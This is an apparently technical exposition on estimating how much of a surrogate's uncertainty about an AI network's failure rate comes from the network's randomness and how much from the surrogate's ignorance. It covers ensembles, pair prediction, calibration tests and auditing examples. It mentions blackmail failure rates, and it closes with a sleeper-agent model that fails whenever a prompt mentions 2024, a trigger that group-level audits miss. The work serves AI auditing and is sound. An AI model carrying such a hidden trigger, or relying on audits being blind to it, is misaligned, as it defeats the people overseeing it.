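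A probe that reads a model's activations before reasoning begins can't predict the model's own randomness. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a probe that predicted the final answer at that point, scoring above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the same prompt runs 100 times, the activations there are identical apart from rounding, so the probe makes the same prediction every time. If half of the runs end in one answer and half in another, the probe is wrong about half of them. Its high score must therefore come from differences between questions.

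A trace can also improve a model's answers without being a valid argument for them. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems whose steps a program can check. All of the training traces were valid, but on the hardest test problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. When they shuffled a tenth of the words in the training traces, the resulting model was almost as accurate as one trained on intact traces, although none of its traces passed the check.

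If removing a sentence from a reasoning trace changes the answer, the sentence affected the answer, but not necessarily through its meaning. To find out how the network uses the sentence, a researcher has to intervene on the network itself, for example to compute causal scores for its internal components.

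## Ensembles, paired samples and second-order predictions

Machine-learning researchers have general methods for dividing a predictor's uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. They designed most of these methods for classifiers, where the randomness lies in the labels, as when people disagree about what a blurry photograph shows. If the predictor is a surrogate, the network's answers take the place of the labels, so the aleatoric part should equal the network's own randomness and the epistemic part the surrogate's ignorance.

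A surrogate that gives one probability per prompt can't represent uncertainty about that probability, and *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) puts the epistemic uncertainty of such a predictor at zero. A second-order prediction represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over probability distributions, which for a yes/no behavior means a distribution over possible failure rates. Instead of predicting a 2% failure rate for a prompt, a surrogate might assign 50% probability each to rates of 1% and 3%.

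Second-order predictions often come from an ensemble of surrogates trained from different random starting values or on different samples of the data. Each surrogate predicts one failure rate, and together these rates form a distribution. Bayesian methods get the distribution from a posterior instead, as BayesLIME does for the coefficients of a linear surrogate.

### Splitting entropy and variance

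Let p₁ to p_M be the predictions of the M members for one prompt, and p̄ their average. The standard split is:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ D(pₘ ‖ p̄)

H is the entropy and D is the divergence. The total entropy on the left equals the members' average entropy plus their average divergence from p̄. Researchers use the average entropy as the aleatoric part because it would remain even if we knew which member was right. They use the average divergence, which is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, as the epistemic part. It is zero when all members agree.

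Suppose two surrogates give failure rates of 0.9 and 0.1 for the same prompt. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction by itself has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is the remaining 0.531 bits. The variance version is the law of total variance, with the members in place of the inputs:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ) + (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

For the same two surrogates, the total variance of 0.25 is the sum of 0.09, the average variance within each surrogate's prediction, and 0.16, the variance between the two predictions. The two openings of a reasoning trace gave the same figures, but in that example 0.9 and 0.1 were the true blackmail rates after two different texts, whereas here they are two guesses about one prompt, and both may be wrong.

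### Surrogates that agree on a mistake

Network B always fails on the same 20 of 1,000 prompts and never on the others. If ten surrogates fitted to it have no input that identifies those 20 prompts, each will predict a 2% chance of failure for every prompt. Their average entropy is 0.141 bits and their mutual information is zero, so the split attributes all of the uncertainty to the network's randomness, although this network has none. The ensemble would give the same figures for network A, where they would be correct because that network fails 2% of the time on every prompt.

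Fitting each surrogate on its own random sample of 1,000 prompts hardly helps. The estimated failure rates then differ by about 0.44 percentage points, so the variance between surrogates is 0.00002, a thousandth of the total variance of 0.0196. With 100,000 prompts per surrogate, the share would be a hundred-thousandth, so more data makes the surrogates agree more closely on the wrong explanation.

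*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that this failure affects nearly all widely used methods. Many of these methods train a network to predict both an average and a noise level. If the predicted average is off, the learned noise level includes the squared error of that average as well as the true noise. In one experiment, the data came from a known curve that oscillates quickly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, with a lot of noise. An ensemble of neural networks failed to follow the oscillations. It overestimated the noise on the left, where its members disagreed very little.

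Jiménez and colleagues' other argument concerns estimation error. The members of a typical ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the effect of the random starting values. To measure variation from the training data as well, they trained networks on 20 datasets with ten random starts each. Every method they tested estimated less epistemic uncertainty than this comparison did, including ensembles whose members trained on resamples of a single dataset.

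Anyone who fits a surrogate can collect new datasets in the same way, by querying the network again. Fitting a new surrogate to each dataset would give a good estimate of the surrogate's estimation error, but it would not reveal the misspecification in the example, because all the new surrogates would lack the same input.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. But for a surrogate of a random network, held-out data with one answer per prompt is not enough, because the ten surrogates would get the same score on networks A and B.

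### Objections to the measures

The split also has problems when the members do disagree. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and shows that entropy and mutual information lack several of them. The table applies the measures to five second-order predictions of a failure rate.

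| Possible failure rates, equally likely | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance between rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.160 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 0 or 0.2 | 0.469 | 0.361 | 0.108 | 0.010 |

The first four rows have the same total entropy because it depends only on the average rate. The third row is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, so Wimmer and colleagues expect the epistemic part to be largest there. But mutual information is only 0.279 bits in that row, compared with 1 bit for a surrogate that has narrowed the rate to 0 or 1. An auditor who has not yet queried the network would conclude from the third row that 72% of the uncertainty comes from the network's randomness.

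The last two rows have the same gap between the possible rates, but the mutual information is almost four times as high in the last row. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier count this among their reasons to prefer the variance version, which treats the two rows alike, in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). Whether that is an advantage depends on the use. In a safety test, the difference between never failing and failing a fifth of the time matters more than the difference between failing 40% and 60% of the time. The variance version also gives a lower value to complete ignorance of the rate than to uncertainty about whether the rate is 0 or 1.

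A more basic objection is that the aleatoric estimate also depends on the surrogate's beliefs, so ignorance distorts both parts of the split. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true randomness. In the example with 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.469 bits, but the network's true entropy is 0 if it always fails on that prompt and 1 bit if it fails half the time.

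Real randomness also makes the estimates less useful. *The Illusion of Certainty*, a 2025 paper by Tim Tomov and colleagues, studied language models that answer ambiguous questions. According to Grünefeld and colleagues, it found that existing estimators do little better than chance once aleatoric uncertainty is more than trivial. A likely reason is that total uncertainty is a good stand-in for ignorance when every question has one right answer, but when a question has several, even a well-informed model should spread its probability over them. By the same reasoning, an estimator that works on a network with greedy decoding may fail on the same network with sampling.

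### Other measures, and sets of distributions

One reply is that no single measure suits every purpose. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive a family of splits, including the entropy and variance splits, from proper scores. A third split counts only whether the most likely answer is wrong. For the surrogates that give 0.9 and 0.1, the total uncertainty under this split is 0.5, of which 0.1 is aleatoric and 0.4 epistemic.

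They found that different measures worked best for different tasks. Mutual information was best at detecting inputs unlike the training data. The measure based on wrong answers was best for choosing which inputs to label next, which for a surrogate means choosing the next prompts to run. When a model may decline to answer, the measure should match the loss used to judge its final performance.

The measure based on wrong answers would be a poor choice for rare failures. If one surrogate gives a failure rate of 2% and another gives 30%, both assign a safe answer the higher probability, so the epistemic part is zero. All the measures in the family also share the weakness of the ten surrogates, since they use only the members' predictions. Besides the disagreement and the average entropy, the decomposition by Alamri and colleagues includes the missing part as a "grounding" term. This term is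 the gap between the predictions and reality, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true distribution. With squared error, it averages 0.0196 for the ten surrogates and network B.

Another reply is to stop putting probabilities on the candidate distributions and use a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members). For a yes/no behavior, this is a range of failure rates, like the intervals in an interval Markov chain. A surrogate with no information gives the range from 0 to 1, so the network's own randomness could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit, instead of a misleading average of 0.721 bits. If the range is 0.1 to 0.9, the network's entropy on that prompt is between 0.469 and 1 bit.

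This addresses Wimmer and colleagues' objection that a uniform distribution can't distinguish ignorance from the knowledge that all rates are equally common. A common way to build the set is to take the range of an ensemble's predictions. For network B, that range is a single point at 2%, which is wrong for all 1,000 prompts. To include the true rate for every prompt, the range would have to run from 0 to 1.

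Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used *probly*, a software package for comparing such methods, to test both distributions over distributions and credal sets on photographs. When the classifier could decline to answer the photographs it was most uncertain about, an ordinary single model did nearly as well as the best methods. The few methods that beat it included both kinds, so the choice between them seemed to matter less than how the ensemble was built. Both kinds were also among the best at detecting unfamiliar photographs. Evidential models, which learn a second-order distribution directly through a special loss function, were among the worst on both tasks.

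These tasks don't show whether a split is correct. An auditor can distrust the most uncertain predictions without knowing where the uncertainty comes from, and Jiménez and colleagues note that total uncertainty is often the useful quantity.

### Two answers to each prompt

The methods so far all learn from one answer per input, which isn't enough to tell network A from network B. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in medicine. For each of many X-rays, a model gives a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. This could be because all the scans are ambiguous, or because half clearly show a break and half clearly don't, but the model can't tell which are which. Two doctors who judge each scan independently would disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and never on the clear ones.

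Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this observation into a way of training. Take a group of prompts that the surrogate treats as the same, and let p be the true failure rate of a prompt drawn from the group. Two separate runs on one prompt are independent, so both fail with probability p². Averaging over the group gives:

Var(p) = P(both answers fail) − P(one given answer fails)²

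The variance of p is the part of the total variance that comes from the surrogate's ignorance, and the rest comes from the model's own randomness. On network B, both answers fail on 2% of the prompts, so the variance of p is 0.02 − 0.0004 = 0.0196. The total variance is 0.02 × 0.98, which is also 0.0196, so none of it comes from the network's own randomness. Network C, from the same example, fails half the time on 40 of the prompts.

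| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one answer fails | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance that both answers fail | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Variance of p (ignorance) | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0096 |
| Own randomness | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Chance that the second fails if the first did | 0.02 | 1 | 0.5 |

Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict the first answer from the prompt, and the second from the prompt and the first answer. They compare using the first answer to a student copying from a neighbor, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the material. If the model's predictions already match the true distribution, giving it one answer can't improve its prediction of the other, as in the column for network A. We can also calculate the variance of p from the last row of the table. For network C it is 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0096.

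The network needs to answer each prompt twice only during the surrogate's training. After that, the surrogate can calculate the variance for a new prompt without running the network. It scores a possible answer twice, once given the prompt alone and once given the prompt and that same answer.

A predictor is calibrated if, among all the inputs for which it gives 2%, the behavior occurs 2% of the time. It is second-order calibrated if it also gives the correct variance of the true rates among those inputs. Johnson and colleagues prove that a predictor that is calibrated in the ordinary sense on pairs of answers is second-order calibrated on single answers, and vice versa. Their proof doesn't assume that the predictor has the right form. A surrogate that ignores an important phrase in the prompt can still give the right variance, because the pairs in its training data show that some prompts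 fail repeatedly.

### What the pairs revealed about images

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photos, each labeled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. They also made a harder version by scrambling the middle of each photo and adding extra classes. The table compares the squared error each method predicted with the error it actually made, summed over the classes.

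| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network, assuming no randomness in the labels | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Pair prediction, best version | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before. Pair prediction was less exact with a more ordinary network design and underestimated its own error by 13% to 24%.

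The method also worked on text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". They then bounded the chance that the model would generate a statement y that is never correct:

1 − q(y) / q(y | y)

Here q(y) is the model's probability for y, and q(y | y) is its probability for y after it has seen y as the first answer. For network B, a surrogate that generates "harmful" gets a bound of 1 − 0.02/1 = 0.98, which matches the 98% of prompts on which the network never gives a harmful answer. In the experiment, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the bound. But the ratio q(y)/q(y | y) was sometimes above 1, and in rare cases above 10,000. This is impossible for a calibrated model, but calibration over pairs of whole sentences is hard to achieve.

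Another test resembles the case of the household agent whose monitor didn't record the phone. Experts crossing a frozen lake always avoided an unsafe patch, but the patch appeared in the input of the model imitating them only half of the time. When it was missing, the model's sampled paths could cross it. An expert's path carries information about where the patch is, so the model's predictions changed when one was added to its input. A filter based on this change rejected the risky paths in favor of safe ones.

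### Pairs for a surrogate that already exists

An auditor can use pairs to check any surrogate without retraining it. If the surrogate gives the failure rate q and the two answers are y₁ and y₂ (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), then the product of the two residuals has a useful average:

E[(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)] = (p − q)²

The network's randomness adds nothing to the expected product of the two residuals because the runs are independent, but it would add to the expected square of a single residual. If the surrogate always predicts 2%, the average product is 0 on network A and 0.0196 on network B. With 1,000 prompts, the estimate for network A has a standard error of about 0.0006, so the two networks are easy to tell apart.

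Johnson and colleagues use these products to build confidence intervals for the true failure rate, and the intervals remain valid even if the surrogate is badly wrong. Earlier work had shown that one answer per input is not enough to build useful intervals of this kind without assumptions about the data.

### More than two answers

Pairs give the mean and variance of the failure rates, but different sets of rates can share both. Suppose one network's failure rates follow the Beta(1,49) distribution from the discussion of safety tests. A second network never fails on 49% of prompts and fails 3.92% of the time on the rest. Both have a mean failure rate of 2% and the same variance, so no number of pairs could distinguish them. With 500 tries per prompt, however, 9% of prompts would produce no failures on the first network, compared with 49% on the second.

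An auditor could in principle detect the difference by sampling a third answer to each prompt. But all three answers fail on only about 4.5 prompts in 100,000 for the first network and 3.1 for the second, so the auditor would need several hundred thousand prompts to be confident of the difference.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the pair method to k answers per input. A surrogate is higher-order calibrated if its whole second-order prediction matches the true distribution of rates among the inputs that get that prediction. The entropy split is then correct on average for those inputs. With k answers, a method can recover the averages of p, p², up to pᵏ. Two answers are enough for the variance split, because p(1 − p) contains no power higher than p², but the entropy split requires more.

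Their simplest procedure works on a surrogate that someone has already fitted:

1. Sort the prompts into groups according to the surrogate's prediction.
2. Run the network k times on each of N prompts from every group and record the share of failures for each prompt.
3. For a new prompt, find its group and return the group's recorded shares as the second-order prediction.

To match the distribution of k-answer shares to within an average of five percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,000 prompts per group with two answers each, or about 7,700 prompts per group with 50 answers each, which is 385,000 runs. The formula doesn't include chance variation in the recorded shares, which can add an average error of up to 1/(2√k) to the failure rates, or seven percentage points for 50 answers. This worst-case guarantee is too loose to be useful for failures as rare as 2%,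 though the actual error may be much smaller.

On the same photographs that Johnson and colleagues used, the aleatoric estimates became more accurate as k rose, and raising k beyond two clearly helped. In three of the groups with the highest entropy, the estimates were 0.46, 0.47 and 0.50, and the true values were 0.47, 0.47 and 0.51. The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-up. People recognized these objects easily, so a better model could too.

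Ahdritz and colleagues note that their method can't be applied to things that happen only once, such as a patient's illness. They also mention the opposite case, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one that can supply as many answers as needed. A network can do the same for a surrogate trained to imitate it.

### Checking the spread that a surrogate gives

Two papers from 2026 cover how to test the quality of an existing second-order prediction. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) take a predictor that gives a mean m and a variance σ² for each input. They compare m with the share of single answers that fail, and m² + σ² with the share of pairs in which both fail. The second-order calibration error is the sum of the average sizes of these two gaps.

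The ten surrogates for network B give m = 0.02 and σ² = 0. The first gap is zero, but the second is 0.02 − 0.0004 = 0.0196. Ciosek and colleagues correct such a predictor by replacing its outputs with the observed values, which here keeps the mean and raises the variance to 0.0196. The corrected ensemble still can't identify the 20 bad prompts, but its variance no longer implies that they result from the network's randomness.

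For predictors that give many different values, they estimate both shares with smooth curves. To guarantee that this works, they first add a little random noise to the predictor's outputs, and the guarantee covers only the noisy version. The estimate's error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. Without the noise or some other way of pooling similar predictions, the error may never shrink in the worst case.

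*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one answer per input. A predictor is "epistemically calibrated" if, among all inputs that get the same second-order prediction, the share of failures equals that prediction's mean. Hoarau proves that if a predictor is calibrated in this sense and the mean is known, the spread gives no further information about the next answer. He presents this as a complement to the position paper by Jiménez and colleagues, who hold that epistemic uncertainty can't be fully estimated because of bias. Hoarau argues that particular predictions can still be trusted if they pass the test.

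The test can catch a wrong mean, but it can't detect the error in the ten surrogates. They predict 2% with no spread, and 2% of the answers fail, so they pass on both network A and network B. The chance that a single answer fails depends only on the mean, and the spread affects only the results of repeated tries, so a test of the spread needs at least two answers per prompt.

Calibration researchers call the variance of the true rates within a group the grouping loss. Even with one answer per prompt, an analyst can sometimes show that this loss is large by dividing the group further. If prompts in French fail 10% of the time and the others 1%, a surrogate that predicts 2% for every prompt misses this difference. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* applies estimators of grouping loss to language models that answer questions. It reports a substantial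 loss, which is smaller for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. The estimators also identify subgroups of questions on which a model is overconfident or underconfident. But dividing a group doesn't reveal differences that remain within the subgroups.

*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* uses several answers per input to decide when a cheap model should pass a question to an expensive one. If the question is ambiguous, the expensive model would be uncertain too, so the call would be wasted. The builder of a surrogate can apply the same rule by querying the model further on inputs where the surrogate's ignorance is large.

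### Predicting the error directly

Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, or DEUP, comes from Salem Lahlou and colleagues. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which the surrogate's expected error exceeds the error of a perfect predictor. A second model learns to predict the surrogate's errors on inputs that the surrogate did not train on. The analyst then subtracts the noise:

epistemic uncertainty at x = predicted squared error at x − estimated noise variance at x

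The method starts from actual errors, so it includes misspecification. Jiménez and colleagues therefore consider it robust to bias, though it requires a second model. According to Johnson and colleagues, Lahlou and colleagues estimate the noise, again using two answers, y₁ and y₂. The average of (y₁ − y₂)² is twice the noise variance, whatever the surrogate predicts.

The analyst can leave out the noise if the network has no randomness, as with a neuron's activation on a fixed text. If the network samples its answers, leaving out the noise would count all of the network's randomness as ignorance. Saves and colleagues did the opposite and counted all of their second model's predicted errors as aleatoric. The same predicted errors can thus be classed as randomness or ignorance, and only repeated runs show how to divide them.

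The second model can also be misspecified. If it has the same inputs as the ten surrogates, it predicts a squared error of 0.0196 for every prompt of network B. This is the right average, but the actual squared error is 0.0004 on 980 prompts and 0.96 on the other 20.

### What each method needs

A surrogate that gives 2% for every prompt has a true ignorance, measured by variance, of 0 on network A and 0.0196 on network B. The table shows the estimate each method would give with plenty of data.

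| Method | What the network must provide | Ignorance on A | Ignorance on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble split | One answer per prompt | 0 | 0 |
| DEUP, assuming no noise | One answer per prompt | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| DEUP with estimated noise | Two answers per prompt | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Pair prediction | Two answers per prompt | 0 | 0.0196 |
| Higher-order calibration | k answers per prompt | 0 for large k | 0.0196 |
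| Direct comparison | The output distribution for each prompt | 0 | 0.0196 |

Each of the two methods that use one answer per prompt gives the same value for network A as for network B. One method's value is correct for A and the other's is correct for B, but you can't tell from the data which network is which.

The auditor can make the direct comparison in the last row when the behavior depends on a single token whose probability they can record. Subtracting q from p then gives the surrogate's error on each prompt. This wasn't possible with stochastic kriging and the other emulator methods, because a simulation doesn't output the distribution of its own results.

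An analyst can fit the surrogate on one answer to each of many prompts and run the model twice only on a held-out set. This is enough for the residual products and for the correction by Ciosek and colleagues. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how best to divide a fixed number of runs between new inputs and repeated answers.

### Guarantees that hold for groups

A calibrated surrogate can be of little use. A surrogate that ignores the prompt and always gives a mean of 0.02 with a variance of 0.0196 is perfectly second-order calibrated on network B. Its estimates are correct for the prompts as a group, but they don't identify any of the 20 that fail. Ahdritz and colleagues likewise state their guarantee as an average over all the inputs that get the same prediction.

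The confidence intervals of Johnson and colleagues have this limit too. If a surrogate gives the failure rate q with variance V, the true rate differs from q by √(V/β) or more on at most a fraction β of the inputs. With q = 0.02, V = 0.0196 and β = 0.05, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.65. It contains the true rate for 98% of network B's prompts, more than the guaranteed 95%, but not for the 20 prompts that always fail.

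Johnson and colleagues explain that β applies across randomly drawn inputs, since for any particular input the true rate is either in the interval or not. An auditor can choose a smaller β to reduce the number of misses. At β = 0.01, however, the interval would cover every rate from 0 to 1, so it would always contain the true rate and the auditor would learn nothing from it about any single prompt.

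The groups also depend on which prompts the auditor collects. In the sleeper-agent example, 2% of the test prompts mentioned 2024 and the model always failed on those. A surrogate that ignored the year would correctly get a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 0.0196 from pairs in that test. Once nearly all prompts mention 2024, the mean is close to 1 and the variance is close to 0, so both of the surrogate's figures are wrong even though the network hasn't changed.
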